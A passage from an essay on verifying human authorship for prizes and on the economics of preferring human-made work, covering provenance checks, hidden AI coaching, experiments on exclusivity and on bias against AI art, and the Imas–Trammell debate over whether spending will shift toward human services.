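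Records of how a work was made are less intrusive. Some cameras attach a digital signature to each photograph, and editing software can then add a signed list of changes. If anyone alters the image without recording the change, the signature no longer matches. The signature shows that the file came from the camera, but a cheat could photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen. Novelists could submit their drafts, which would expose anyone who had pasted in whole chapters. Drafts would be weaker evidence against someone who retyped a machine's text and added plausible corrections, or who had a model write the drafts too.

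Some schemes rely on the author's word. Since 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has licensed a "Human Authored" mark for books whose authors declare that they wrote the text themselves. Being caught in a false declaration could be very embarrassing, which may deter writers with a reputation to lose but will do less to deter unknown ones.

For the novel prize, the best method is probably to combine drafts with interviews. The trustees could collect drafts from the five shortlisted authors and have the judges question each of them for an afternoon about choices in the book. A novelist who had studied a machine's text closely might still pass, but the preparation would take much longer than writing the prompt.

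### Winners with hidden coaches

An AI barred from a contest can still advise the people who enter it. If a novelist took its advice but wrote every word herself, no detector would flag the book, her drafts would be genuine, and she could explain the book better than anyone.

Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, has said that he would be almost invincible if he had help just once or twice in a match. He would not need to know the move, only that there was a winning chance in the position. To detect cheating, investigators compare players' moves with the moves a chess program ranks highest. This works well against someone who copies a program throughout but is nearly useless against a single hint.

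A few hidden coaches can also cast doubt on many winners. Suppose 12 of the 120 novelists secretly use a coach that makes each of them three times as likely to win as each of the other 108. Counting each coached novelist as three gives 108 + 36 = 144, so the chance that the winner had a coach is 36/144, or 25%. Over ten years, the chance that at least one winner had a coach is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Readers who suspected this might respect all ten winners a little less, including the honest ones.

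A human would still win the prize every year, but in some years a machine's coaching would have affected which novelist won. If better coaches cost more, the result would also depend partly on what the novelists could afford.

Whether this is cheating depends on what the audience wants to honour. Readers have long accepted that writers get a lot of help from other people. Ezra Pound cut large parts of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and the editor Gordon Lish cut some of Raymond Carver's stories by more than half, but readers still credit the work to Eliot and Carver. In chess, officials can enforce a clear rule that players may study with computers for months before a game but may not use them during it. That rule wouldn't work for novelists, who plan the book as they write it, so the trustees would have to decide which kinds of advice to allow and then mostly trust writers to comply.

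## What people pay for human origin

Outside prizes and tournaments, customers rather than trustees decide whether a person must have done the work, and they decide by choosing what to buy. Some economists expect those choices to protect human work even if machines become better at everything. If part of what a customer wants from a song or a suit is that a person made it, a machine cannot supply that part. This is true almost by definition, so the dispute is about how many customers feel this way and how much they will pay.

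### Reasons to prefer a person

The economist Daniel Susskind points out that people may care about both how a task is done and how well. Some of their reasons are aesthetic. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling and also marvel that a human painted it. The physicist Leonard Susskind (no relation) finds Einstein's theory of gravity more beautiful because Einstein developed it from something a child could notice, the pressure on the soles of one's feet in an accelerating lift.

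People also value achievement. They enjoy watching someone outdo other human beings, which helps to explain why people still watch humans play chess after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A sprint between two robots would probably draw a smaller crowd than an Olympic final, even if the robots were faster.

Empathy is a different sort of reason to want a human. Software can already recognise some emotions from people's faces better than people can, but Susskind distinguishes understanding an emotion from feeling it. A dying patient may want somebody to feel their suffering with them, which a machine that feels nothing cannot do. He warns against extending this argument to every job that involves friendly contact. Shoppers use automated checkouts and taxpayers use software because most of them wanted the task done and did not much mind losing the conversation.

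Besides customers' tastes, Susskind expects comparative advantage and morality to preserve some human work. Even if Lionel Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he should leave knitting to others, because he would lose a fortune by giving up football. Similarly, if machines were better than people at everything, people might still do the tasks where the machines' lead was smallest, though perhaps at wages too low to live on. As for morality, many people think that a human judge ought to pass sentence even if a machine would do it more consistently.

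### Wanting what others cannot have

A preference for human work could also come from a desire for exclusivity. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people want a thing more when others want it and cannot have it. In their basic model, a person who gets enjoyment worth *v* from an object values owning it at

*v* + α × (*w* − *v*)

Here *w* is what the object would be worth to the person who wants it most among those who can't have it. The number α (0 ≤ α < 1) measures how much the owner enjoys that person's unmet desire. The second part counts only if *w* is larger than *v*.

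Suppose a reader would get $60 of enjoyment from a signed first edition, a rival collector would get $100, and α is 0.5. The reader values the book at 60 + 0.5 × (100 − 60) = $80 if the collector cannot get a copy. If the collector has one too, or never wanted one, the reader values it at $60.

Imas and Madarász tested the idea in four experiments. In the first, 118 people could buy a T-shirt that was unavailable elsewhere. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought a shirt at the drawn price. People do best by bidding honestly under this rule, because their bid affects whether they buy but not what they pay. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people could not.

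In the second experiment, the researchers auctioned a single shirt. When they barred two people at random from a group of six, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more on average than six people did when nobody was barred, even though fewer rivals should normally mean lower bids. In other auctions, they barred the people who had shown the least interest in the shirt and told the others so. Bids were then much closer to those in an ordinary auction.

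The third experiment, with 446 people online, tested the role of unmet desire more directly. Each participant bid for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. One, two or three coin tosses would decide whether other people lost the chance to buy it, so more tosses meant more people might miss out. Some participants knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, and some knew that the others wanted it no more.

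| Coin tosses | Average bid if the others wanted it more | Average bid if the others wanted it less |
|---|---|---|
| One | $3.67 | $3.33 |
| Two | $3.99 | $3.20 |
| Three | $4.35 | $3.24 |

Bids rose with the number of tosses only in the middle column. The small changes in the last column could easily be chance. Among participants who knew the others were keen, 51% raised their bids as the number of tosses increased and 20% lowered them, so the taste for excluding others is common but far from universal.

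In the last experiment, 100 people bid for the same print in two situations. The median bid was $4 if everyone could buy and $6 if a random 40 could not. A seller would have made more profit by turning away 40% of the customers, as long as a print cost at least $2 to supply.

These experiments are good evidence that people will pay to have what others lack, at least for small purchases. They don't show that the maker has to be human, since a company could print only ten numbered copies of an AI-generated picture. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that limiting copies adds less value to AI-generated work than to human-made work. In his experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, raised the value of human-made work by 44% but the value of AI-generated work by only 21%.

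Suppose people would pay $10 for either print if there were many copies. They would pay $14.40 for the only copy of the human-made print and $12.10 for the only copy of the AI-generated one. The exclusivity premium, meaning the extra amount they pay because others cannot have the print, is $4.40 in the first case and $2.10 in the second. (The percentages don't tell us whether the two prints really start at the same price. If the AI print started at $6, its only copy would fetch $7.26.)

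Imas's explanation is that AI work seems endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller promises. A buyer might suspect that the same model could make another near-identical picture. Sellers may be able to weaken that suspicion, however, and AI-generated work does sometimes sell for high prices. Columbia Business School reports that a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million in November 2024. A 2025 auction of AI art at Christie's raised $728,784, including $277,200 for one work by Refik Anadol, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). Anadol is a human artist with an international reputation, so his buyer may have been paying for a human connection. Ai-Da's buyer may have been paying for novelty, which will fade as robot portraits become common.

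A novel is easy to copy, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If people value human origin for its exclusivity, being human would help a novelist sell signed first editions, her manuscript or an evening in her company, but would do little to raise the price of the paperback.

### What people say about human work

Most of the evidence that people prefer human work comes from experiments that show them the same work under different labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many of these experiments. When researchers labelled paintings as AI-made, people liked them less and rated them lower for beauty, profundity and worth. An AI label lowered ratings even among people who said they could not tell AI work from human work. The usual explanations, which overlap with Susskind's, are that people value the effort behind a work, its link to a maker and the experiences of a human mind.

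Alwin de Rooij combined the results of such studies in a meta-analysis, *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on how people perceived a work's sensory qualities, how they responded emotionally and how much they valued it, and a moderate one on the meaning they found in it. This pattern makes sense if people care more about the mind behind a picture than about how it looks.

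The effect varied widely between studies. It also varied with participants' age, which may mean that attitudes are changing from one generation to the next. In PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, De Rooij said that the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies and needed testing in galleries and museums.

AI models have the same bias. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and 13 models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. Both groups favoured passages labelled as human, and the models did so more strongly. They also praised a feature of the writing under one label and criticised the same feature under the other. The models probably learned this from human writing and ratings. If so, replacing the novel prize's judges with AI might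 not remove the advantage of a human name on the cover.

How much people value human origin depends largely on what they compare a work with. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people judged a piece labelled as human-made to be more creative beside works labelled as AI-made than beside other human works. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues) likewise found that a preference for human art emerged when people compared the two kinds directly, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. A large supply of AI pictures could therefore make a human label more valuable, as long as customers see both kinds together and believe the label.

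Researchers also disagree about whether people dislike AI work or just favour human work. MIT Sloan describes experiments in which people who knew who or what had made the content rated human work more highly but showed no aversion to AI work. If so, customers might willingly buy AI work whenever no human alternative is available at a similar price.

### What people actually pay

In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they did not actually have to pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), participants had to decide whether to give up their own money and time for a story.

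The researchers recruited 654 Americans and showed them a short biography of the author Jason Brown. Everyone read the first part of the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in Brown's style. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half were told ChatGPT had. The story was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, and it broke off as he began replying to a student. To read the ending, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of work copying out text. A random draw then set the price, as in the T-shirt experiment.

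Participants who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the biggest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the two groups' average offers for the ending differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and they spent almost the same time reading. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. When these participants thought a machine had written the story, they rated it half a standard deviation lower but offered no less for the ending.

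The result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on surveys, but it does not prove that people will pay nothing extra for human writing. Across all participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer about 4.8 cents higher. A drop of 0.28 standard deviations would therefore predict a fall of about 1.3 cents, too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. Participants had also read about half of the story, which broke off at a cliffhanger. Someone who wants to know what the professor will do may pay to find out, even if they would never have chosen a book by ChatGPT.

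What people say they would pay and what they actually pay might differ for several other reasons. Of the people who said they would pay more for human writing, 64% mentioned writers' livelihoods. They may sincerely want writers to earn a living but leave it to other readers to pay. A survey also prompts people to think about who made something, whereas a customer may be thinking about the plot. Finally, Abel and Johnson's participants chose in private. In public, people could buy human work to show their values, as they might buy handmade furniture for a room that guests will see.

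The type of product matters too. Imas and Mandel's bidders could become the sole owner of a print, while reading the last page of a story gave no one sole ownership of it. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that human origin adds more to the price of a unique object than to the price of a text anyone can read. Testing this directly would require selling both kinds of product to the same people.

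Evidence from real markets is mixed. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examines an online image marketplace that accepted only human work until December 2022, when it began to allow AI-generated images if sellers labelled them. The sample covered more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and producers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The study found that buyers treated AI images as a substitute for human ones, despite the labels. Goldberg calls the possibility that AI will squeeze people out of such markets "a real policy concern". However, someone who needs a picture of a handshake for a company website has little reason to care who took it, so a preference for human origin is less likely to show up in this market.

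The evidence from music is more favourable to humans. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that AI-generated music receives only 1% to 3% of streams despite its large volume, and attributes the human share to an "authenticity premium" that audiences grant to verified human work. This overstates the effect of authenticity, because famous musicians have years of fans, radio play and marketing behind them, and most unknown human bands get hardly any streams either. Comparing new AI acts with new human ones would be fairer. At least one record company thinks AI acts can make money, since Hallwood Media signed the AI singer Xania Monet in a deal worth $3 million.

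### Spending as people get richer

The extra that people pay for human work might grow as they become richer, even if it is small today. Imas begins his case for this with Starbucks. Machines can make coffee easily, and the company spent years automating its shops. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas, because customers responded to handwritten notes on cups and other small acts of hospitality.

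Imas thinks that whole economies will move the same way. In 1900, about 40% of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2% are. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things and workers moved to where the spending went. Such a change has two causes. The price effect is that people buy a different mix of things when relative prices change. The income effect is that cheaper goods leave people better off, and better-off people want different things. Imas cites a 2021 study in which Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than 75% of past shifts between sectors to income effects.

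Suppose a household spends 20 out of an income of 100 on services whose value depends on a person providing them, such as live music or personal training. If each 1% rise in income raises that spending by 1.3%, and AI triples the household's income, it will spend about 83 out of 300 on these services. Their share of income rises from 20% to 28%, although the household also buys far more machine-made goods.

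Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes the arts, teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. He expects it to take a larger share of spending as people get richer, because the wish to have what others lack is harder to satisfy than the need for goods such as washing machines. As evidence, he notes that the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

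One commenter on Imas's essay objects that if only a few people can afford such services, everyone else will compete to provide them. There might be plenty of jobs for personal chefs, but at very low pay. Imas accepts that his argument works best for rich countries. Poorer ones that have relied on manufacturing exports could be in trouble.

### Why new products may win

Philip Trammell, another economist, reaches a gloomier conclusion in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He asks what share of all income will go to workers once machines can do everything except be human. He first shows that a mild taste for human performances could in theory take over the whole economy. One version of his model measures a person's satisfaction as

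*N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods the person has and *L* the quantity of human performances. However large *K* becomes, machine-made goods can never give more satisfaction than *N*, while performances can never add more than 1. In a competitive market, the price of each good is proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit would bring.

The table gives the share of spending that goes to performers. *L* stays at 1 throughout because the number of performers per person cannot grow much. *N* stays at 10 in the middle column and grows in step with *K* in the last, where people keep inventing new products.

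| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Performers' share, no new products | Performers' share, new products |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 30 | 20% | 3% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Without new products, people eventually have so much of everything that another machine-made item is worth almost nothing to them. Its price collapses, and nearly all spending goes to performers. Inventing new products always gives people something else to want, so machine-made goods keep their value and the performers' share of spending shrinks. That share would still rise eventually if the number of products, *N*, grew much more slowly than output.

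Trammell thinks history looks like the last column. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would then spend their money on singers. That prediction would have been wrong, because people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. In a comment on Imas's essay, he notes that the rich have apparently spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have since the Dark Ages. He adds that we are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share we spend on performers is still close to zero. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of the economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

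A distinctive identity may not protect a product either. The original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, though nobody else can make it. Other companies kept inventing drinks that some people liked better. Trammell concedes that human sport might be an exception, because even a vast effort might not produce a machine people would rather watch than Messi.

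Time is another obstacle. A concert takes up an evening, so the better the machine-made alternatives become, the more a listener gives up by going. Many people would refuse to sit through a mediocre film even if the ticket were free. Some passengers already prefer a driverless taxi, so for them a human driver has negative value.

Competition for status might not help workers much. If machines made most goods almost free, human time would be one of the few scarce things left to show off with, and rich people might hire large entourages. But they can also compete by owning things that make money, as they do now with sports teams and rocket companies. The Forethought essay predicts that wealth will gradually concentrate among people who compete by investing rather than spending.

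Imas replies that he predicts only that the relational sector will take a growing share of spending and that people will continue to work in it. He does not predict that workers' share of all income will rise, or even hold steady. Suppose this sector makes up 30% of the economy and pays most of that to workers, who also earn a good deal in the other 70%. If the sector grew to 50% while machines took over all other work, workers' share of total income could still fall.

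Imas also reads the history of craftsmen differently. In his account, factories ruined most weavers and carpenters when ordinary households could barely afford clothes and chairs, so they bought the cheap ones. He expects people to return to the human-made version once the basic product costs almost nothing. Trammell answers that comparing rich and poor people today cannot settle this, because both choose from the same products. For example, how a medieval lord with 40 times the average income spent his money would be a bad guide to how an American with the same budget spends it now.

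Trammell has the stronger argument about the long run, since Imas's model leaves out the invention of new products, which a very capable AI would presumably speed up. Imas may still be right about the next few decades in rich countries. But his strongest-looking figure, that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, is weak evidence of a preference for people. Schools and hospitals employ people mainly because machines have not been able to do the work. Nobody can tell from today's payrolls how many parents would pay extra for a human teacher once a machine taught just as well.

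### Whether the preference will last

Susskind doubts that many people would insist on a human no matter how much better the machine was. A patient may prefer a human doctor when doctor and machine are both right nine times out of ten. If the machine becomes right 99 times out of 100, the same patient will probably choose the machine, even if they still value the doctor's company. Such a preference protects human work only while the machine's advantage is small. Moral objections could last longer, because someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to sentence a prisoner can object however good its judgements are. But Susskind suspects that improvements in the machines will test even these convictions.

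Tastes may also change, with or without AI's influence. In 1979, the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a program could compose like the great composers only if it had wandered through the world and felt joy, grief and loneliness for itself. Susskind imagines later listeners who prefer a machine's music because no person wrote it. They might be awed by a system that seemed to draw on everyone's life instead of one composer's.
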